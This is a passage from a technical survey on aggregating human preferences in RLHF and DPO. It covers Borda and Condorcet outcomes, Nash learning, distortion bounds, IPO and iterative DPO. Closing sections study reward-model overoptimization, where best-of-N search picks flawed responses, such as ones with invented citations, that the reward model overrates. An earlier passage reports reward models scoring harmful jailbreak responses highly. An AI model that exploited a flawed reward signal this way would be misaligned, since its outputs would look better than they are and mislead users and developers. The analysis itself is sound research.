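The two groups in the example are a case of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions the rater followed, or the day of the week. They prove that if every pair is compared equally often and the model can give every response any score, Bradley-Terry scores still match the Borda ranking whatever the hidden context. RLHF without a KL penalty would then pick the Borda winner. The condition on the model matters because, as *Axioms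 for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, no rule with a linear reward can reproduce the Borda ranking in general.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile, meaning its percentile among all the responses in each person's ranking, averaged over people. A percentile reflects the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units, showing it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per user. But a response with the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so RLHF would train the chatbot to leave it out.

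More data can't fix this, because comparisons alone don't determine average value. In the A, B, C example, suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 0.2, C at 0.1 and A at 0. A has the higher average value, 0.55 against 0.145 for B. Suppose instead that the majority values A at only 0.2 and the minority values B at 1. B now has the higher average, 0.505 against 0.11. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so the comparisons are too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that learns from such comparisons gets the order of average values wrong for some population. They also show that preference learning usually does recover this order when the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response.

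Borda scoring also gives people a reason to lie. In the example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B. If about two thirds of them did so, B's average win rate would fall below 0.55 and A would come first.

The researchers also looked at hidden context in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both.

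Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution because the two kinds of labels disagree about it. Judging each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution cut the jailbreak figure to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard combined model. The method detected the conflict without information about which labels followed which instructions. The developers still had to decide how much weight to give each aim, and here they chose to be cautious.

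### When RLHF follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can pass over the response that a majority prefers. They answer that developers usually have only one person label each pair, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. If the data contain each pair of a prompt's responses exactly once, the fitted reward model ranks the responses by their number of wins. A response that beats all the others in the data, called the Condorcet winner, has the most wins, so RLHF ranks it first.

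The theorem is correct, but with one label per pair, each majority is just one person's choice. Suppose a different random person labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the fit gives all three the same score. So the Condorcet winner in the data is often not the Condorcet winner in the population. A reward model also shares information between prompts. If thousands of similar prompts each supply one such set of three labels, A beats B in about 55% of the combined data and B always beats C, so the model again ranks B first.

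Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labels. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose replacing each pair's labels with one label for the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two others, B beats one and C beats none, so A ranks first. This method requires enough labels to identify the majority's choice. With a 55–45 split, that takes about 270 people for 95% confidence.

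### Cycles and richer representations

The majority's preferences form a ranking in the A, B, C example, but they can also form a cycle, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model fit with equal data on each pair gives all three responses the same score.

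Cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. If three people rank three responses at random, they produce a cycle one time in 18, and 100 responses contain 161,700 sets of three. A cycle among mediocre responses is harmless if the aim is to find the best one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that there must be a cycle when there is no Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner can exist alongside cycles.

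Whether a cycle arises for a reward model depends on which responses its features distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form the cycle just described. A reward model that uses only the first feature must score the first and third responses equally, even though two thirds of people prefer the third. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses but still can't fit the choices, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$, whereas score differences around any loop add up to zero.

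A reward model's avoidable loss has two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and it falls as the representation gets richer. The agreement cost is the loss that remains because no single score fits the preferences the representation captures. Richer representations tend to raise this cost by exposing more conflicts. The same split applies to DPO, whose implicit reward is also a single score.

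Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of kinds of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They represented each item with a pretrained text encoder and varied the number of dimensions. In all three datasets, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they take as evidence that a representation can be too rich.

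That conclusion goes too far, because if a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, as their theory assumes, it can express every reward the coarser one can. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise as the representation gets richer. In the three-response example it stays the same. The best reward gives equal scores with either representation and loses 0.057 per comparison, though the loss is classified differently. A minimum at an intermediate size must come from how the experiment chose or fitted the rewards. Splitting the loss is still useful for diagnosis. When most of the remaining loss is agreement cost, neither a larger network nor more comparisons will remove it.

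### How the pairs were chosen

Developers often construct pairs by best-of-$N$ sampling. A model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best. The rejected response is either the worst or one chosen at random from the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such pairs when the judge always follows a true reward.

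The answer is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same model. Let $F(s,a)$ be the share of the model's responses to prompt $s$ that are no better than $a$. When each individual response is rare, the fitted reward approaches

$$r(s,a)\approx (N-1)\log F(s,a)+\text{constant}.$$

The learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, so the best response still comes first. But the differences between scores depend only on the responses' percentiles and $N$. A response at the 90th percentile scores 1.8 more than the median response if $N=4$, and 8.8 more if $N=16$, however much better it really is. This affects RLHF with a KL penalty, but not a method that picks the highest-scoring response.

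No such formula exists for the usual ways of choosing the rejected response. The better response wins every comparison, so the likelihood has no finite maximum unless something limits the scores. When the scores are limited, the fits approach those for independently drawn rejected responses as $N$ grows. A larger $N$ makes each comparison more decisive but leaves out many comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are plentiful and most of the budget goes to generating responses.

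When judges don't share a reward, the way the rejected response is chosen can change which response the fit ranks first, even if the population and the candidates stay the same. Suppose the candidates are A, B and C, and each judge is drawn at random from the population in the example. If the rejected response is picked at random from the other two, A beats B in 55% of their comparisons and C never wins, so the fit ranks A first. If the rejected response is always the judge's least favorite, A's supporters always record A over C, and B's supporters always record B over A. A then never beats B in the data, so the fit ranks B first.

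### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't assign scores to responses. It works with the probability that one response beats another, estimated for any pair, and treats the choice of policy as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and a random person picks the better one. The method looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

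$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi'}\big[p(a\succ b\mid s)\big].$$

Because the game is symmetric, its solution is the von Neumann winner from dueling bandits research, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. If a Condorcet winner exists, the solution is always to choose it. In the example, Nash learning therefore picks A however rarely people compare B with C, as long as the estimated win probabilities are accurate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar case in which Borda scoring picks red even though three out of five people put blue first, and calls that outcome counterintuitive.

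When there is a cycle at the top, the solution mixes responses. For the even cycle, it gives each of the three a probability of one third. If instead the first beats the second 90% of the time, while the second beats the third and the third beats the first 60% of the time, the solution chooses the third response two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. The third gets the most probability because it beats the first, even though the first has the highest average win rate, 0.65 against 0.50 for the third.

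With such mixtures, a response can become less likely to be chosen as it gains supporters. If the first response beat the second only 70% of the time, the first response's probability would be one quarter instead of one sixth. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list this failure among the properties of maximal lotteries in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and note that the Borda rule doesn't share it. They add that with only two responses, both methods always choose the one with more support, even if the split is 50.1% to 49.9%.

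### How much average benefit can be lost

A policy can have a high average win rate, or beat every other policy, and still bring people little benefit on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They assume that each person assigns every response $x$ a value $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(a)-u(b)))$. A higher $\kappa$ makes choices less random. With $\kappa=5$, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

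The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many responses. This is 1.08 for $\kappa=1$, 2.5 for $\kappa=5$ and 5 for $\kappa=10$.

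For example, suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With $\kappa=5$, the special response wins 50% of its comparisons, because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. The data look as if all the responses were equally good, but the special one has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a preference ten times as strong shifts the win rate by less than ten times as much.

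Nash learning attains this lower bound exactly, even when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Without such a limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, and at most the square of that lower bound (6.4 for $\kappa=5$). With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

The exponential case relies on unequal comparison frequencies, like the reversal in the A, B, C example. Take three responses X, Y and Z, and let $\kappa=5$. For 97% of people, Z is worth 1, X 0.2 and Y 0, while the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. X has an average value of 0.19 and Y 0.03, and X would win 71% of direct comparisons with Y. But suppose almost all the data compare X or Y with Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, mostly because 3% of people strongly prefer it, and X beats Z 3.2%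 of the time, so the fit ranks Y above X. This ranking does no harm if the policy can choose Z. If the reference policy almost never writes Z, however, the KL limit leaves a choice between X and Y, and RLHF picks Y, which is worth less than a sixth as much as X. At $\kappa=10$, a similar population can make the ratio of X's average value to Y's more than 600.

These are worst cases, and this one requires a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reports that RLHF can then come close to the best possible average value, and that a mismatch causes only a moderate loss unless it is extreme. InstructGPT's first round of comparisons was probably close to the matched case, since most of the responses came from the supervised models.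 Datasets that mix responses from many models have a larger mismatch.

Public chatbot leaderboards also fit a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from many people. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. This uneven sampling would be harmless if the votes followed a Bradley-Terry model, but it can change the ranking when voters' preferences differ.

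### Different answers to the question of what is best

A language model could vary its responses in proportion to people's first choices, giving A 55% of the time and B 45%. This amounts to picking a person at random and following their ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to lie about their preferences.

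Pairwise data don't contain enough information to follow this rule exactly. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts B first. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half of people put B first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy that gives each group's favorite at least a guaranteed fraction of that group's share. An adjustable setting moves the policy toward the Condorcet winner.

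With unlimited data, the methods give these results in the example with A, B and C:

| Method | What counts as best | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit, all pairs equally common | the highest average win rate | B |
| Bradley-Terry fit, unequal frequencies | the top score in the closest model, weighted by the data | A or B, depending on how common B–C comparisons are |
| Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels | the most victories in majority votes | A |
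| Nash learning | a policy that no other policy beats on average | always A |
| Following a random person's ranking | each response in proportion to the people who rank it first | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Maximizing average value | the greatest average benefit | A or B, depending on strengths of preference that the comparisons don't show |

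## Training a policy: reward model with reinforcement learning versus direct optimization

Even if a single reward explains people's choices and has been learned exactly from the comparisons, the KL penalty keeps the RLHF policy from always picking the best action, and $\beta$ determines how often it picks a worse one.

### What the KL penalty leaves in the limit

For a single state, combining the logarithms in the penalized objective gives

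$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\beta(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

$\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum because $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and the KL divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal. It is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

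For the three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0 and a uniform reference policy, the optimum is:

| $\beta$ | First action | Second action | Third action | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |

These figures assume the exact reward, so more comparisons cannot improve them. At $\beta=1$, always taking the best action scores −0.10 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of $\log 3$), which is worse than the uniform policy's 0.53 and the optimum of 0.61.

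The optimum also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy picks the best action only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ picks the best action 52% of the time instead of 98%. At $\beta=1$ it does so only 2% of the time, and its most probable action is the second one. The best action can still be identified because it has the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability, 1.9 compared with 1.3 for the second action and 0.7 for the third. But a language model that samples its responses from the policy does not use these ratios.

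A user who wants the best action must therefore lower $\beta$ as the amount of data grows. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats this as a dilemma, because a policy with no KL penalty ends up giving one fixed response to each prompt, which is undesirable in a language model. It proposes defining success as matching a target distribution, in which better responses are more probable but no single response has to be chosen every time. It adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards variety, so the policy can approach this target as the KL penalty fades. A fixed response is the right outcome for someone who wants only the best action.

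### Deriving DPO from the same optimum

DPO solves the formula for $\pi_\beta$ for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. That is convenient because $Z(s)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. Putting the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss for a winner $w$ and a loser $l$:

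$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid s)}\right).$$

In the three-action example with $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy picks the first action about 55 times as often as the second. Since $0.1\times\log 55=0.4$, the policy implies exactly the true reward difference, and so the true win probability of 0.599. Minimizing the DPO loss with unlimited data therefore leads to the same policy as RLHF, provided that:

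- the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- the policy network can represent $\pi_\beta$, and the reward model in RLHF can represent the true reward;
- the comparisons determine the reward differences between all the actions;
- the reference policy gives every action some probability, since the logarithms are undefined otherwise;
- training reaches the minimum of the loss, and in RLHF also the maximum of the penalized objective.

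Poor coverage affects the two methods differently. If the data compare only the first two of three actions, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two actions' probabilities. At $\beta=1$, a policy with probabilities 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99 then fits the data as well as the optimal policy, although it nearly always takes the third action, which is the worst. In RLHF, the penalty applies to all three actions. If the reward model keeps its scores between 0 and 1, even the largest error in the third action's score gives that action a probability of at most 0.52.

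The DPO loss can also fall while the winner becomes less likely. If a winner and a loser each have a probability of 1% under the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, training that lowers the winner to 0.1% and the loser to 0.001% reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.49. The freed probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a general result by Song, Swamy and colleagues that DPO needs data covering every policy it might end up with, while RLHF needs data covering only the optimal one. RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL penalty on responses its own policy produces. A hybrid method called HyPO relies on this by keeping the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adding a KL penalty measured on fresh responses, which need no labels. The survey instead attributes the difference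 between DPO and RLHF to exploration, because RLHF generates its own responses, but with a fixed reward model those responses add no information about what people prefer.

### When a model cannot represent the answer

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO when one of the networks is too limited. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimization, and evaluates each policy by the penalized objective under the true reward.

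Most of their examples use three actions. Two are equally good and the third is poor, but the poor action's features lie exactly halfway between those of the good ones. A linear function of the features must therefore score the poor action at the average of the two good ones, and it cannot express that both are better. Let the good actions be worth 1 and the poor one 0, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. The results depend on which model has to use these features:

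| Model restricted to the features | Value reached by RLHF | Value reached by DPO |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| only the policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| only the reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When only the policy is restricted, RLHF learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy in the restricted class. A policy in this class can make the poor action rare only by favoring one good action over the other, so RLHF's policy takes one of the good actions almost every time. DPO favors neither because the two good actions do equally well in the comparisons. Favoring the first would fit its wins over the poor action better but fit the second's wins worse. These effects balance at the uniform policy, which takes the poor action a third of the time. Neither a smaller $\beta$ nor a larger reward difference changes this result.

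When only the reward model is restricted, the same balance leads it to give all three actions the same score. RLHF then keeps the reference policy, while DPO, whose policy can take any form, finds the optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that the two methods always give the same policy if both models can express exactly the same reward differences.

If the reward model and the policy are both too limited, but in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can perform better, sometimes by luck. In one example, the only available reward model wrongly prefers one good action to the other. This mistake also lowers the probability of the poor action, so RLHF scores 0.73 and DPO 0.67. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but only by about 0.000005.

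In practice, the reward model and the policy often differ in size. Shi and colleagues note that Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, a difference that could favor DPO. But the policy also has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy writes one token at a time, and the right probability for each token depends on the value of everything that could follow it. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size.

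### How many comparisons each method needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the loss in true reward when the data are finite. They assume a linear reward with $d_R$ features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to the usual rescaling. Apart from constants, logarithms and factors for coverage, the error from limited data is of order

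$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 1,000 features in each model and $\beta=0.1$, the two expressions are equal at 100,000 comparisons. The RLHF expression is smaller than the DPO expression below that number and larger above it. The omitted constants could substantially change the crossover point, and the DPO bound applies only once $n$ is large enough.

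The KL penalty also adds to the error of both methods, by an amount that does not shrink with $n$ if $\beta$ stays fixed. In this analysis RLHF can set $\beta$ to zero, but DPO cannot because $\beta$ is in the denominator of its bound. The best $\beta$ for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which for $d_P = 1{,}000$ would be 0.1 with 100,000 comparisons and 0.01 with ten million. With these choices of $\beta$, both methods approach the best action at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, and the remaining difference depends on whether $d_R$ or $d_P$ is larger.

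If the true reward isn't linear, the bound for RLHF gains a constant of up to twice the reward model's largest error, which more data can't remove. Nika and colleagues show that DPO can avoid this constant by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow, assuming that the policy class contains the penalized optimum. This assumption matters because, in the example with two good actions, DPO stays at the uniform policy for every $\beta$ when the policy is restricted.

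Shi and colleagues find a different advantage for reward models, even when the reward model and the policy both have $d$ features and can represent the answer. In their task, a response has two tokens, and only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. A reward model has to learn only those $k$ weights. A policy must choose the first token before the second, so the first token's probability also has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. In their construction, this makes the probability depend on the other features too, so the policy has to learn all $d$ weights.

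The squared error in the estimated reward differences is then of order $k\log d/n$ for the reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. But the estimator that achieves this must search about $10^{23}$ sets of ten features for the best one. A faster estimator has an upper bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or a million comparisons here. With that many comparisons, the faster estimator's upper bound is 0.008 and the lower bound for DPO is 0.001, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for the slow estimator. Developers usually use neither estimator and fit reward models by plain maximum likelihood.

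### Nearly certain labels and IPO

DPO is one of many methods that train a policy on fixed comparisons by minimizing some function of the log-ratios. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies which policies such methods can learn. It notes that they cannot, in general, find the policy that no other policy beats, which is the target of Nash learning. Its benchmark is a policy that minimizes the expected loss for every pair at once. For DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, that policy is $\pi_\beta$. With mixed preferences such a policy may not exist, but the paper extends its result to cases where some policy comes close to minimizing the loss for every pair.

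Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the benchmark exists and the data cover the responses it would give, a policy with nearly the lowest loss must be close to the benchmark. How close depends on the curvature of the loss. When the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, policies some distance from the benchmark can have almost the same loss. The DPO loss flattens out when one action almost always wins.

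At the extreme, it has no minimum. If the first of two actions wins with probability $p$, DPO aims for an implied reward difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is infinite at $p=1$. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to solve this problem. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one,

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l\mid s)}-1\right)^2 .$$

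Averaged over the labels, this loss is smallest when the implied difference is $2p-1$, which never exceeds 1. With two actions, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the methods lead to these policies:

| Win rate of the first action in the data | Difference DPO aims for | DPO's probability for it | Difference IPO aims for | IPO's probability for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 0.20 | 55% |
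| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 0.80 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 0.98 | 73% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% | 1 | 73% |

Raising $\beta$ to 10 lowers IPO's last figure to 52% but leaves DPO's at 100%. So when a label is certain, $\beta$ no longer keeps DPO near the reference policy.

This matters for language models even when people's preferences are far from unanimous. Most pairs have only one label, so a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probability of every rejected response toward zero, including responses that 40% of people would have preferred. Developers often stop training early, which limits how far these probabilities fall.

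A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem, but in RLHF a developer can limit its scores before training the policy. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, the first action's probability cannot exceed 73%, the same limit as with IPO.

When the Bradley-Terry model is true, IPO's squared loss can set targets that no policy can meet exactly. In the three-action example, the target differences are 0.20 between the first and second actions, 0.29 between the second and third, and 0.46 between the first and third. The first two add up to 0.49 rather than 0.46, so no policy can meet all three. The mismatch is small, and IPO still ranks the actions correctly when all pairs are equally common. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives them probabilities of 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01. This is less concentrated than DPO's solution, so values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between the two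 methods.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the losses on a standard summarization task. IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logarithmic one, as their theory predicts. Removing the reference policy from the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Both methods can alternate between training and data collection. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses, people or a stand-in for them compare the responses, and DPO training continues on those comparisons.

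One benefit is that the new comparisons involve better actions. Suppose again that the reference policy picks the best of the three actions 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time. If it supplies both actions in every comparison, only about 1% of the data compare the best action with the second-best. After a successful first round at $\beta=0.1$, the policy picks the best action 52% of the time and the second-best 47% of the time, so about half of the new comparisons are between them.

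The benefit can reverse when a policy is nearly deterministic. If it picks the best action 98% of the time, about 96% of its pairs contain the same action twice and provide no information. Language models rarely write identical responses, but their responses can become very similar. A sampling rule called PILAF draws some of its pairs from two altered versions of the policy, one further from the reference policy and one closer to it.

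Fresh comparisons can also reduce the harm from a limited model. Shi and colleagues give three actions rewards of 24, 12 and 0, but the features force the worst action's score to lie halfway between the other two. RLHF and ordinary DPO, which learn from the reference policy's uniform comparisons, both give the best action a probability of 59%, because the model can fit the comparison between the second and third actions only by reducing the best action's lead. A policy that collects its own data picks the second action less and less often, so this comparison becomes rare. The best action's probability then rises to 87%, the highest the example allows.

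New comparisons don't always help DPO. If the two good actions are worth 12 each and the policy has to use the same features, DPO returns to the uniform policy even when PILAF chooses the new comparisons. The uniform policy's value is 8.0, compared with 9.9 for RLHF with the true reward.

Shi and colleagues show that online DPO with PILAF nearly follows the gradient of the penalized objective when the policy's implied reward is close to the true reward. The approximation can become much worse when rewards are large or the fit is poor.

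### A comparison on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They first trained it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot responses. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward, so they could measure each policy's quality exactly. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000 others, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

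They made the policy too limited by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model too limited by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO with the limited policy and the true reward, while DPO did better with the full policy and the limited reward model. DPO also did better when both were limited, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. When neither was limited, multiplying the rewards by up to four increased RLHF's lead, as the theory of online DPO predicts.

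Unlike in ordinary practice, the DPO policies in this experiment trained on their own fresh responses, and the loss used exact win probabilities calculated from the true reward instead of individual labels. The limited reward model seems to have learned from the dataset's own comparisons, which may not agree with the true reward. DPO's advantage over the limited reward model could therefore come partly from better labels.

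A second experiment compared ordinary DPO with reward modeling on the same fixed data, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. Both started from the same trained GPT-2 model and reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward model increasingly outperformed the reward implied by the DPO policy, whether the labels marked the better response or the safer one. This reward model had no special method for finding the few features that matter, so the advantage of a separate reward model on small datasets seems to extend beyond the case the theorem covers.

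Studies with larger models have also produced mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite two from 2024, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward signal was good. DPO did better in the original DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues describe the reward model there as relatively weak.

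## Searching for high scores under an imperfect reward model

For a short list of actions, a guarantee about pairs extends easily to the whole list. If each wrong action outscores the best one with probability at most $p$, then among $A$ actions

$$P(\text{some wrong action scores highest})\le (A-1)\,p.$$

This is the union bound, and it holds even if the errors are correlated. For two actions with a gap of 0.4, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that $p$ is at most 1% after about 240 comparisons. With nine rivals that each trail by 0.4, keeping the total at 1% requires a $p$ of about 0.11%, or about 350 comparisons per rival. Because $p$ falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, the number needed per rival grows only like $\log A$. For the $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, it would be about 56,000.

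But each response would need its own 56,000 comparisons, and nobody can compare $10^{470}$ responses even once. Nearly all of a reward model's scores therefore have to come from features that responses share. If the reward is linear in $d$ known features and the data cover them well, every error comes from the same $d$ estimated weights, so all the errors shrink together as comparisons are added, however many responses there are. If the reward model has the wrong form, its error on an unfamiliar response can stay large even as its accuracy on the compared responses improves.

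### Why the top-scoring response tends to be overrated

The simplest kind of search is best-of-$N$ sampling with the reward model as the judge. Suppose that true rewards and scoring errors are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a response with score $\hat r$ then has an expected true reward of

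$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid \hat r]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\;\hat r .$$

If both standard deviations are 1, a response's true reward is, on average, half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. For 10,000 responses, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. Half of the apparent gain is error, but searching more responses still finds better ones.

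Overoptimization is worse than this because true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising. It can happen when the reward model badly overrates a few responses. Suppose that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model scores almost every response correctly. One response in 10,000 has a flaw, such as an invented citation, that gives it a true reward of 0, but the model gives it the top score of 1.

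| Responses searched | Average score of the chosen response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | less than 0.001 |

The root-mean-square error of this reward model is only 0.01. There is also a 67% chance that a training dataset of 2,000 comparisons, which has 4,000 responses, contains no flawed responses.

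### More data first, or more search first

If a share $q$ of responses is flawed, the average true reward in this example is

$$V(N,q)=(1-q)^N\,\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

The factor $(1-q)^N$ is the chance that the search finds no flawed response, and $N/(N+1)$ is the average reward of the best of $N$ sound ones. Suppose that more data drives $q$ to zero. The result then depends on which limit comes first:

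$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\,\lim_{q\to 0}V(N,q)=1,\qquad \lim_{q\to 0}\,\lim_{N\to\infty}V(N,q)=0.$$

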